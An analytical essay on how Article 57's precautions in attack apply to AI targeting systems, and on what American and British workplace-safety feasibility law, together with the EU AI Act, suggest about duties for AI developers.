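Software now proposes targets, recommends weapons and, in some drones, selects the target itself. The law of armed conflict has no special rules for this, so Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to a target whether a program or an analyst proposes it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to 2, that international law covers military AI at every stage of its life cycle. But Article 57 applies to the people who plan and decide upon attacks, and months or years before an attack, engineers settle much of what makes an AI system safe or dangerous for civilians.

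### Checking a target that software proposes

*The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) analyses an invented case that British defence scientists helped devise for ethics training. In the case, a decision-support system (software that advises a commander) recommends an urgent strike. Its information on civilian movements is wrong, and the strike kills an excessive number of civilians.

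If the system had reported that no civilians were there, the commander could lawfully have used that report in two ways. The first was to trust the system, provided that it could verify facts to the legal standard and the commander had good grounds for believing so. Even then, the commander had to consider any other information reasonably available. The second was to have staff review the output. Many AI systems cannot show how they reached a result, so the staff might have had to collect and reassess all the intelligence by hand. Sari and Evans compare attacking without either safeguard to flipping a coin.

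Verifying targets is difficult whether the system or a person does it. To build a system that verifies targets by itself, engineers would have to express the required certainty as a number, and nobody agrees whether a high level of certainty means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Manual review slows targeting to human speed, which removes much of the reason for having the system.

People who review an AI system's output may be tempted to glance at it and approve it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, in many cases confirming only that the target was male, although they knew the system made mistakes. If the reports are accurate, the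 officers verified almost nothing in those cases, since being male does not make someone a fighter. The briefing warns more generally of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it may be wrong.

### Choosing the method and calling off the attack

The duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm may not cover advisory software. Sari and Evans argue that a program whose output only feeds into a commander's decision is no more a means or method of attack than briefing slides are. The duty would apply if the program nominated targets and other units struck them with no decision in between, because automated attack is a distinct method. Human Rights Watch takes a broader view and treats a party's adoption of AI for targeting as a choice of method.

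Sari and Evans's distinction is hard to maintain when the human decision takes 20 seconds. An officer who approves the output without examining it barely counts as a decision-making stage, so by their own test the system looks much like a method of attack. The duty of constant care applies however lawyers classify the software. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that commanders must exhaust all precautions, including constant care, before and during any assessment of proportionality.

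The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins when a problem "becomes apparent", which assumes that someone can notice it. A program trained only to find missile launchers will not detect children who walk into view. For a system that selects people as targets, the problem may be that a soldier is trying to surrender. Sari and Evans think it may be unlawful to put such a system into service if it cannot recognise such changes. Where software only advises, the operators need to see how old its data are and how uncertain its results are, and they need time to stop the attack. The system in the training case did not highlight its uncertainties or explain its recommendations.

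### Precautions during design, testing and legal review

Nobody can add these abilities on the day of an attack. Commanders can rely on other people's tests of a system instead of testing it themselves, but their precautions are then only as good as those tests.

Suppose a program correctly flags 90% of military lorries and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. When the developer tests it on 1,000 of each, it flags 900 military lorries and 50 civilian ones, so about 95% of its flags are right. An army then uses it on a road where only one lorry in 20 is military. Out of 2,000 lorries, it flags 90 of the 100 military ones and 95 of the 1,900 civilian ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The program's error rates for each type of lorry haven't changed, and an officer watching the screen would see no sign of trouble. The useful precaution was to test the program on a realistic mix of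 traffic, or at least to tell the army what mix the test had used.

Human Rights Watch argues that armies are fielding AI faster than anyone can test it, and that withdrawing a bad system later is not an adequate safeguard because people may already have died. One example of this pace is ASGARD, a British targeting system meant to cut the time between finding and striking a target from hours or days to minutes. The army awarded the contract in January 2025 and deployed a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. That leaves little time to learn how the system fails, although an exercise is the right place for a prototype.

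Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare and determine whether the law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. This review is the treaty's main check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but advisory software may fall outside it, for the same reason it may fall outside the duty to choose means and methods. The review also does not apply to a company developing a product independently of any government, so it may begin only when the product is nearly finished and changes are expensive. Article 36 does not set a minimum level of reliability either.

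### When the attacker causes the shortage of time

Armies value many AI systems for their speed, but that speed leaves less time for checking. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances but argues that a party should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On this view, an army that chooses an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to justify a missed precaution.

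This is the clearest statement of the argument that a party cannot rely on infeasibility it created, though the briefing cites no judgment that applies it. Similarly, under the general law of state responsibility, a state can plead force majeure when an unforeseen event makes it impossible to meet an obligation, but not if its own conduct caused the situation. The parallel is imperfect because force majeure excuses a state for breaking a rule, whereas feasibility determines what the rule requires.

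A reply based on military urgency is that the accepted definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, and speed is one of them. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and if it is aimed at a town, striking it quickly can also protect civilians. An army that checks every target at human speed may lose soldiers, or the war, to an enemy that does not. Commanders have also always chosen to compress attacks into a short time. A surprise attack on hundreds of targets at once works because the enemy has no chance to disperse or fire back. If the law treated every such choice as self-created infeasibility, a rule about precautions would become a limit on how fast wars may be fought, and states have never accepted such a limit.

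This reply is convincing when the enemy controls the timing, but much less so for fixed targets. Sari and Evans observe that a headquarters attacking planned targets at a time it chooses should verify them with greater certainty than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. Attackers can also do most of the checking for a surprise attack before it starts.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 fixed targets and an analyst needs two hours to check each one properly. An army with 50 analysts working 12-hour shifts can check 300 targets a day. If it strikes all 1,000 on the first day, having checked none beforehand, at least 700 go unchecked. But the same analysts could have checked the whole list in the four days before the attack, without warning the enemy or delaying any strike. On the day of the attack, they could then focus on rechecking whatever had changed.

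Human Rights Watch's rule is therefore too broad if it covers every use of a faster tool. It is persuasive when the attacker could have made time for the check without giving up a real military advantage, as appears to have been the case in the Minab strike.

### Whether an army must use AI that would spare civilians

Under the International Law Association group's rule, an army must use the guided weapons it has where this is feasible and would spare civilians. That rule could extend to AI. If a program identifies civilians more accurately than tired staff officers, not using it seems comparable to not using an available drone. Supporters of military AI go further and claim that its speed, accuracy and certainty improve compliance with the law generally.

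The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* describes a chapter by Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock that criticises this reliance on comparisons between humans and machines. One reason for caution is that an army rarely replaces a person with a program without changing anything else. Suppose its staff used to plan 100 strikes a month, of which 10 hit the wrong target. With software, they plan 300, of which 15 hit the wrong target. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, but the number of mistaken strikes has risen. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards, which would prevent such a duty from arising yet.

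A duty to use AI is easiest to defend for software that can only warn of possible errors, such as a program that compares a target list with recent satellite images and flags buildings that have changed. A false alarm loses the army some time, while a missed change leaves the staff no worse off than they would be without the software, provided that they still make their own checks. The misplaced trust in Maven before the Minab strike suggests that this condition matters.

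The case is weaker for software that nominates targets, because its mistakes can start an attack that nobody would otherwise have planned. An army would need evidence from realistic conditions that the software reduces total civilian harm, not just harm per strike. If the rule for guided weapons applies, the army would not be obliged to buy either kind.

### Whether the duty binds companies

An engineer who sets a program's confidence threshold two years before a war may affect thousands of attacks, but is hardly one of "those who plan or decide upon an attack" under Article 57. Neuman's broader test of authority and practical ability doesn't clearly include the engineer either, because the engineer can take some precautions but has no authority over the attack.

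Sari and Evans conclude that the Geneva Conventions do not directly bind private companies and that the law does not compel them to build only systems that armies can use lawfully. It reaches them indirectly, by several routes in the case of the United Kingdom:

- Helping someone commit a grave breach of the Conventions is a crime, which can cover an employee who aids a disproportionate attack.
- If a company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, the state is responsible for what the company does.
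- The government must refuse an export licence where there is a clear risk that a product will facilitate serious violations.
- Non-binding standards, such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, ask companies to respect the law of armed conflict.

Criminal liability and export control both concern how someone will use the product. Neither requires a developer to run a particular test, and a careless design is not in itself a grave breach. Unless another rule forbids it, the United Kingdom may develop and possess an AI system that it could not lawfully use, so it has no obligation to stop a company from doing the same.

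However, company engineers are becoming more closely involved in attacks. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that many AI products need constant monitoring and updates from the supplier during use, and that some armies will depend on the supplier's advice. An engineer who adjusts a targeting system during a campaign, at the request of the officers choosing the targets, is much closer to planning an attack than one who finished work before the war. This involvement may also put the engineer in danger, because civilians and company property can lose their legal protection in some circumstances.

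Companies have some reason to comply voluntarily, since a law-abiding army cannot use an unlawful product. But Sari and Evans note that most small AI firms have no lawyers who know this field and that their investors want speed. Larger firms word their commitments carefully. Palantir, for example, accepts responsibility for ensuring that its products are "informed" by its customers' legal obligations, which may be a weaker commitment than ensuring that the products comply with them.

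### What states could require by contract

A state can close part of this gap when it buys the system. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, 2026) examines how military purchasing relates to the responsible use of AI. Sari and Evans want the British defence ministry to decide what the law requires for each use of AI, turn that into performance requirements, and explain them to companies early in development. In its main policy on military AI, the ministry devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and tells companies to get their own legal advice.

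Companies can also follow a voluntary, practical guideline, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that states need such a shared framework because companies make the important design choices long before deployment. A contract has an advantage over a voluntary framework because the buyer can refuse to pay.

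The terms below are one way of dividing the work:

| Duty in Article 57 | What a contract could require from the supplier | What the armed force must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Show the age and source of the data and the uncertainty of each result | Consider other information and decide whether it is enough |
| Choose means and methods | Test the system in realistic conditions and disclose where it fails | Decide whether it suits this place and target |
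| Refrain from excessive attacks | Estimate the number of civilians at risk, with a margin of error | Weigh the expected harm against the military advantage |
| Cancel or suspend | Provide a reliable way to stop, and warn when performance declines | Keep watch and give the order |

The last column cannot be empty, because armed forces keep their legal duty when they delegate a task to a machine or a supplier. Contracts also have a weakness that better drafting will not easily fix, which is that the state can enforce the terms but the people under attack usually cannot. A government in a hurry can easily waive a test it had demanded.

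### When an AI system starts the fighting

AI could also make mistakes about whether to use force in the first place. For example, armed underwater drones defending a country's coast might mistake two foreign warships passing lawfully through its waters for attackers and sink them. The UN Charter governs the decision to use force, but neither it nor the general rules on state responsibility specify how careful a state must be about its facts.

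Under strict liability, the country would have broken the law however well it had tested the drones. States seem more likely to accept a standard of objective reasonableness, under which an honest mistake is not a violation if a reasonable state could have made it. After the United States shot down a civilian airliner in 1988, believing itself under attack, it suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and several other governments seemed to agree.

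Legal scholarship has begun to list what a reasonable state would do before handing such a decision to a machine. It would train the system on enough good data, test it during development and again in realistic conditions, and review its legality. It would also take three less familiar steps:

- require a very high level of confidence in the system's performance
- have friendly hackers try to break into it
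- run it against an opposing AI system

The third step addresses a danger that testing a system on its own would miss. One country's drones might use sonar to examine another's, which jam it in response. The first drones would treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the second would treat any shot as an attack and sink the first. Both systems would have acted as trained, without either government deciding to fight.

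States might reply that these extra checks go beyond what is reasonable. The same proposal includes a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that would make them compulsory. This standard has the advantage of not depending on what other states do. Under a reasonableness standard, a court might come to accept rushed testing if every government rushed its drones into service. The demand for very high confidence also works as a sufficiency standard, since a system that could not reach that level would have to stay out of service. But the proposal does not give a figure for "very high", and no state has yet adopted it.

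### Data centres and precautions in peacetime

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone aimed at something nearby. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls the attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres there were still not working normally 11 days later. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine.

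According to Lawfare, Iran argued that the American military had used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues in response that the public record does not establish any military use, and that an attacker must verify such use before striking. Iranian state television had claimed that the attacks were meant to identify the centres' military role, which reverses the order the law requires.

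The defender has duties too, and for data centres most of them fall in peacetime. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, make this point about both location and protection, arguing that peacetime decisions may determine the risk to civilians when war breaks out. The Just Security analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out three precautions that a state could take:

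1. Keep military work out of data centres that serve civilians. South Korea built a separate centre for defence documents, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.
2. If the armed forces need a commercial provider, put their work in physically separate buildings or modules. Amazon makes self-contained units of this kind for the US Department of Defense.
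3. If separation is impossible, at least avoid sharing a site with critical civilian services such as health care and banking.

All three apply only as far as feasible. Israel, for instance, argues that commercial clouds give it computing power that state-owned centres could not. Putting military and civilian systems in separate buildings may also not fully separate them, since they rely on some of the same cables and electromagnetic spectrum, as McKenzie and Massingham point out in *Taking care*.

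Separating military servers from civilian ones matters more because states disagree about which damage an attacker must count as civilian harm. In the American and Israeli view, a building that houses military servers can become a military objective as a whole, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count it. Under the first view, a hospital's records may be protected only if the defender has already stored them away from military servers.

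The defender's duty falls on the state, although a company often chooses the site and may be the only one that knows which customers share a building. A government could require its cloud provider to disclose where military work runs and to keep that work away from essential services, but it would have to do so when it signs the contract, years before anyone knows whether there will be a war.

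## What workplace-safety law shows about feasibility rules

American and British employers have worked under duties much like Article 57 for more than fifty years. Their record is more relevant to AI than that of any war, because in both cases the party creating the danger is usually a business that has time to prepare, and precautions mostly cost it money. The International Law Association group wanted commanders to ignore expense, but workplace regulators cannot, and the two countries treat cost quite differently.

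### The American statute and the Supreme Court

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 led to the creation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which limits workers' exposure to toxic substances. For each substance, the U.S. Code requires OSHA to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even if regularly exposed to the hazard for an entire working life.

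Congress meant the feasibility qualifier as a limit. Senator Peter Dominick had warned that an earlier draft, read literally, could close every business in the country, because no job is free of risk.

The Supreme Court first considered these words in a case about benzene, which causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had little evidence of how much harm benzene did at 10, but assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it chose the lowest level it thought feasible. In 1980 the Court struck down the new limit. The main opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA must first show a significant risk that the new limit would reduce. As a rough guide, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand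 chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust. Breathing the dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can end in permanent disability. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, one in 12, had its most disabling form. OSHA had set a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for making yarn. The industry wanted 500. OSHA expected 13% of yarn workers to have at least mild symptoms at 200, and a quarter at 500. A union wanted 100, but OSHA rejected that as beyond the industry's technological capabilities.

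The manufacturers argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between the standard's benefits and its costs, which OSHA estimated at $656.5 million. The Court disagreed, five to three. It read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done", its dictionary definition, and reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above everything except what would make protection unachievable. If a cost-benefit comparison supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms but a limit of 500 was feasible, choosing 1,000 would disregard the words of the statute.

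The Supreme Court suggested that the statute's general requirement that standards be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" might stop OSHA from requiring five respirators when one protects a worker just as well, even if the industry could easily afford five. Together with the benzene ruling, this means the American rule applies only to significant risks, and probably only to precautions that add some protection. These limits answer a common worry that feasibility rules would oblige people to take every conceivable precaution against every trivial risk.

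### How OSHA tests a limit

Neither ruling explained in detail how to tell whether a limit is feasible. Courts mostly use a two-part test that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out in a 1980 case about lead.

To establish that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet it in most of its operations, using equipment and working methods that exist or that the industry could develop in time. One firm's success in meeting the limit can be good evidence, and OSHA may push an industry to develop new technology. To establish economic feasibility, OSHA must estimate the costs of compliance and show that they are unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. A limit can be feasible even if some weak firms fail.

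The cotton dust standard applied the test of technological feasibility process by process. OSHA set a limit of 750 micrograms per cubic meter of air for weaving because it found that engineering controls there might not be feasible "even with massive expenditures by the industry". Mills had four years to install ventilation and other controls. Until then, they had to provide respirators and move workers who could not wear one to a less dusty job if there was a vacancy. After the four years, a mill could still be excused from engineering controls to the extent it could show they were infeasible. Employers therefore had to protect workers even while they could not yet make the air clean, and a rule for civilian AI could usefully copy this feature.

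The economic half of the feasibility test has no real equivalent in Article 57, which does not excuse an army from compliance because it would go bankrupt. It also left some workers less protected. An appeals court found that OSHA had not shown its new limit to be affordable for mills that process cottonseed. According to a Justice Department brief, those mills remained subject to the old limit of 1,000 micrograms, although studies consistently found impaired lungs among their workers.

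### What happened to the predicted costs and the disease

The cotton dust standard cost less than anyone in the litigation had argued. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of Congress, reported that compliance had cost textile manufacturers about $83 million a year. OSHA had forecast about $280 million a year, with both figures in 1982 dollars. Mills had replaced old machinery with faster, cleaner models, so part of the spending paid for itself.

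The disease became rarer than OSHA had predicted. Official estimates of its prevalence in the 1970s range from about 12% to 20% of textile workers, and by 1983 the figure was around 1%.

The standard probably did not cause all of the improvement. Foreign competition was forcing American mills to modernise anyway, and it closed many of the dustiest. The later figures also rely heavily on employers' own medical checks, which missed workers who had become too ill to stay. But the improvement is still large after a generous allowance for these problems, and the cost did not destroy the industry.

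Forecasts of this kind often come from the companies that will have to pay, and those companies know far more about their processes than the regulator does. A developer who says that a safeguard would make its product unworkable has a similar stake in the answer and a similar advantage in knowledge. Cotton dust is only one case, and some rules have cost more than regulators expected, but the cotton dust record is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that a precaution is infeasible.

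### Britain's gross disproportion test

British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses this phrase for its main duties, but judges had already worked out what it meant in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949).

Edwards, a miner, died when an unsupported side of an underground road collapsed on him. The Board argued that supporting every road in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal replied that the law did not require this, because not every road needed support. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before the accident. The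 Board had not shown that it met this test, so Edwards's widow won.

The 1974 Act also puts the burden of proof on the employer, even in a criminal trial. Once the prosecution has shown that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in 2002 against the objection that it violates the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer is the one who knows what alternatives it considered and what they would have cost. The rule goes further than the study group's presumption about Article 57, which rests on inference, because the British statute itself places the burden on the employer.

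The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has never adopted a formula for how gross the disproportion must be. Its guidance cites evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested that a firm could be required to spend up to three times the benefit to reduce risks to workers, and up to ten times to reduce high risks to the public. The guidance also tells officials to ignore whether a particular employer can afford the measure. A struggling firm therefore owes its workers the same protection as a rich one, whereas the American economic test can allow a struggling industry to provide less protection than a rich one.

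British practice adds a sufficiency standard to the cost test by limiting risk. The regulator generally treats a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable however expensive it would be to reduce.

The European Commission thought the British qualifier weakened employers' duty too much. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and lets states relax this only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that the gross disproportion defence let British employers escape responsibility in many other cases. In June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case (C-127/05). It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that British law protected workers less than the directive demanded.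 Because the Commission lost largely for lack of proof, the judgment is better read as tolerating the British test than as endorsing it.

The 1974 Act also protects people who do not work for the employer, including the public. In July 2005, the day after a failed bombing in London, police watching a block of flats mistook Jean Charles de Menezes for one of the bombers. They let him board a bus and then an underground train, where officers shot him dead. No officer stood trial, but in November 2007 a jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under the Act. The prosecution had listed 19 failures in planning and control. One was that the specialist firearms team arrived hours after commanders had asked for it. The court fined the police £175,000.

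This is the closest civilian law comes to a judgment on the duty to verify a target. The jury could find that the organisation had failed without deciding that any one officer had been reckless. The need to prove individual recklessness defeated most of the criminal cases about air strikes. The jury also held the police to the standard even though the operation was urgent and dangerous.

In Britain, 651 employees died at work in 1974, compared with fewer than 150 workers a year recently. Much of the decline reflects the closure of coal mines and heavy industry, and no one can say how much is due to the qualifier or to any other part of the Act.

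### One hazard under three tests

Ordinary negligence law is often explained with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An actor must therefore take the precautions whose burden is smaller than the harm they can be expected to prevent.

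Suppose an industry employs 20,000 people and a toxic dust kills ten of them each year. The industry makes $400 million a year in profit. Foreign competition prevents it from raising prices, so its plants would close if safety costs used up that profit. The regulator values each death avoided at $10 million and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. Four measures are available, each adding to the ones before it. All these figures are invented.

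| Measure | Extra cost a year | Deaths prevented a year | Value of those deaths | Hand formula | Gross disproportion | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | $10 million | 4 | $40 million | Required | Required | Required |
| Enclosed machines | $40 million | 2 | $20 million | Not required | Required | Required |
| Automated handling | $60 million | 1 | $10 million | Not required | Not required | Required |
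| A new process | $900 million | 2 | $20 million | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The Hand formula requires only ventilation, which leaves six deaths a year. The gross disproportion test also requires enclosed machines, even though they cost twice their calculated benefit, and this reduces deaths to four a year. A feasibility rule adds automated handling, because the industry can afford the $110 million that the first three measures cost together, and this reduces deaths to three a year.

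The benzene ruling would not let the industry stop any earlier. With four deaths a year among 20,000 workers, someone who worked there for 45 years would face about a 0.9% chance of dying from the dust, nine times Stevens's figure of one in a thousand.

A sufficiency standard could demand more than any of them. If the law capped each worker's yearly chance of death at 1 in 10,000, the level British regulators apply to the public, the industry could have at most two deaths a year. It would have to either shut down or adopt the new process and lose most of its plants. Some American law works this way. For example, pesticide residue on food must be low enough for "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", whatever that costs (Keating 2018, *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*).

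Keating ranks the three American approaches, normally, from strictest to most permissive as safety, feasibility and cost-benefit analysis. That order depends on the industry being able to pay. If the same industry earned only $30 million, ventilation would still be feasible, but adding enclosed machines would raise the total cost to $50 million and close plants. Feasibility would then require less than the British test, which ignores ability to pay. If the industry earned $5 million, even ventilation would be infeasible, although it would prevent four deaths and be worth four times its cost. A feasibility rule that counts the industry's finances can therefore be stricter than negligence law or much weaker, depending on how profitable the industry creating the danger is.

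### The case against feasibility analysis, and Driesen's reply

This variation is central to Masur and Posner's (2010) attack on American practice, *Against Feasibility Analysis*. Using one OSHA rule and one Environmental Protection Agency rule, they concluded that feasibility analysis leads to both too much and too little regulation and has no normative justification. In a blog post with the same title, Posner called it "conceptually confused and economically incoherent" and said it should appeal to neither supporters nor opponents of regulation.

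In the example above, requiring automated handling at $60 million to prevent one death would be overregulation, and leaving the poor industry without ventilation would be underregulation. Masur and Posner also objected to how regulators decide where feasibility ends. Regulators look for plant closures, but a firm may close a plant and move its workers elsewhere, or dismiss workers without closing any plant. An agency can also change whether a rule counts as feasible by defining the industry more broadly or narrowly. And an industry may be able to afford a rule only because it came before another expensive rule rather than after.

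David Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, replied that the first charge is circular. Spending more than the benefit is "over"-regulation only if comparing total costs with total benefits is the right test, and Driesen thinks that test leaves out who pays. Suppose saving one worker from a painful death by cancer costs $10 million. A plain cost-benefit analysis treats that cost the same whether the industry spreads it over a million televisions, so that each buyer pays $10 more and hardly notices, or it shuts down much of an industry and 10,000 people lose their jobs.

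Driesen had set out the underlying principle in 2005, in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*. Costs spread thinly across consumers do almost no harm to anyone, while cancer and unemployment fall heavily on particular people. A regulator should therefore reduce serious hazards as far as it can without causing widespread plant closures. The later article cites research finding that people who lose a job are less happy even after finding another. Plant closures accounted for between 43% and 49% of job losses among long-term employees in the years Driesen examined, so they are a reasonable, if incomplete, sign of unemployment.

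Keating defends the same conclusion on different grounds. A person may sensibly give up a limb to save their own life, because they bear the harm and also get the benefit. When a company imposes a risk, one person is injured and others profit, and adding up the gains and losses hides the fact that they fall on different people. Keating also argues that avoiding serious physical harm deserves priority over ordinary gains, because such harm takes away the basic ability to act, and few benefits can increase that ability to the same degree.

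These arguments are a good answer to the charge that feasibility has no justification, but a less complete answer to the concern about overregulation. A rule that adds $10 to the price of a television is trivial, but a hundred such rules are not, even though each would pass Driesen's test on its own. Driesen accepts that legislators could find it useful to review the combined cost of a whole programme afterwards, but regulators cannot tell from the feasibility principle alone when that cost has become too large. One could also ask why money should be spent to save one life through automated handling if the same amount could save five elsewhere.

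The two sides used the same rule to argue about whether cost-benefit or feasibility analysis gives a clearer answer. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) cut the exposure limit for a metal compound that causes lung cancer from 52 micrograms per cubic metre to 5. At a limit of 1, the estimated cost was between $552 million and $570 million a year, and the estimated benefit was between $53 million and $1.382 billion. Driesen points out that costs fell within the range of possible benefits for five of the six limits OSHA considered, so comparing them could not identify the right limit. Masur and Posner themselves could narrow the best limit only to between 1 and 10. Feasibility analysis led to a limit of 5, because OSHA had concluded that anything stricter would destroy at least one industry.

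Driesen has the better argument on clarity, but the same facts also count against the rule. OSHA applies one limit to every industry that uses chromium. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA*, the agency originally proposed 1 microgram per cubic meter of air and ended at 5. When the weakest industry determines the limit, workers in stronger industries get less protection than is feasible for them, because those industries might have met a stricter limit. A public-interest group asked the court to make OSHA set separate limits, but the court left the choice to the agency.

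Definitions can distort cost-benefit analysis just as badly. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down a ban on most asbestos products. Across all the banned products, the ban would have cost roughly $2 million to $4 million for each life saved, which many supporters of cost-benefit analysis would accept. The court got $43 million to $76 million by looking at asbestos pipe alone. Driesen is right that Masur and Posner compared the real faults of feasibility analysis with an idealised version of cost-benefit analysis, both on this point and on the difficulty of predicting technology.

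Masur and Posner's argument about underregulation is much stronger. Driesen responds that many hazards have several sources, so a regulator that must go easy on a poor industry can be stricter with rich ones that add to the same pollution. That works for smog over a city, but it doesn't help a cottonseed worker whose lungs are damaged by the dust in one building. When a hazard has a single source, a test based on what the industry can afford protects people least where the business is financially weakest, and no argument about how costs are spread makes up for that.

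This matters for AI because some developers lose money for years while investors fund their growth. If the test were what a developer or its competitors could afford out of profits, an industry running at a loss might owe the public very little. The British approach avoids this by disregarding ability to pay. It would also let a rich developer omit a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, whereas the American rule would require it. The gross disproportion test is probably the better way to decide how much a developer must spend, because harm to an outsider is just as serious when the company that caused it is poor.

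### Slow rules and recent changes

OSHA must itself show that a limit is feasible before issuing it, and this takes a long time. In 2012 congressional auditors found that its standards had taken more than seven years on average to issue. It took another court order, in 2002, to speed up the chromium rule. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) counted seven health standards issued in the previous two decades, one of which Congress revoked, compared with six in 1978 alone. Most exposure limits were more than 40 years old, and tens of thousands of chemicals had no limit.

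The strictness of each rule may be part of the reason. A 1981 article hosted by the Cato Institute argued that "overregulation can cause underregulation", because people who expect a regulator to set far too strict standards will prefer that it do nothing. Industry lawsuits and political pressure have also slowed OSHA, and a cost-benefit test would give opponents another set of numbers to dispute. The British system largely avoids the problem because its duty applies to every employer and every hazard without waiting for an official to write a limit. Such a duty is better suited than a list of approved safeguards to a technology that changes every few months.

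The American statute also imposes a general duty on employers to remove recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA cited SeaWorld under this duty after a killer whale drowned a trainer in 2010, and proposed barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales. An appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, noting that SeaWorld had introduced similar limits after the death, which made it hard to call them infeasible. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that close contact with the whales was part of the show.

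In July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt much of Kavanaugh's reasoning. The agency would stop applying the general duty to dangers inherent in certain professional activities, such as live entertainment and sport, where removing the danger would fundamentally change the activity. This limit resembles economic feasibility, since both protect an activity from safety measures that would end it. It also gives more weight to how an employer describes its business, because a company that defines its product by the dangerous feature can argue that no precaution against it is possible.

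The feasibility wording for toxic substances remains unchanged in the current U.S. Code. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which could weaken OSHA in many disputes. That decision should matter less here, because the Court defined "feasible" in 1981 and said in the 2024 ruling that its earlier rulings on particular statutes would stand.

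## What AI laws and company safety policies already demand

The European Union's AI Act comes close to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I in one clause, which requires companies to reduce certain risks "in as far as technically feasible", though no AI statute copies the article. American states have mostly imposed a weaker requirement, that large developers publish a safety plan and follow it. In their own policies, developers make some firm promises, but they also set goals they may miss and standards they will meet only if their competitors do.

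### Europe's feasibility clause

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies some of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for whatever it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

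Suppose a hiring program marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, which disadvantages women who took time off to raise children. The provider should first try to rebuild the program to ignore such gaps. If some of the effect remains, the provider could have a person review the affected rejections, and it should tell employers about the problem. It may not skip straight to the warning just because that is cheaper.

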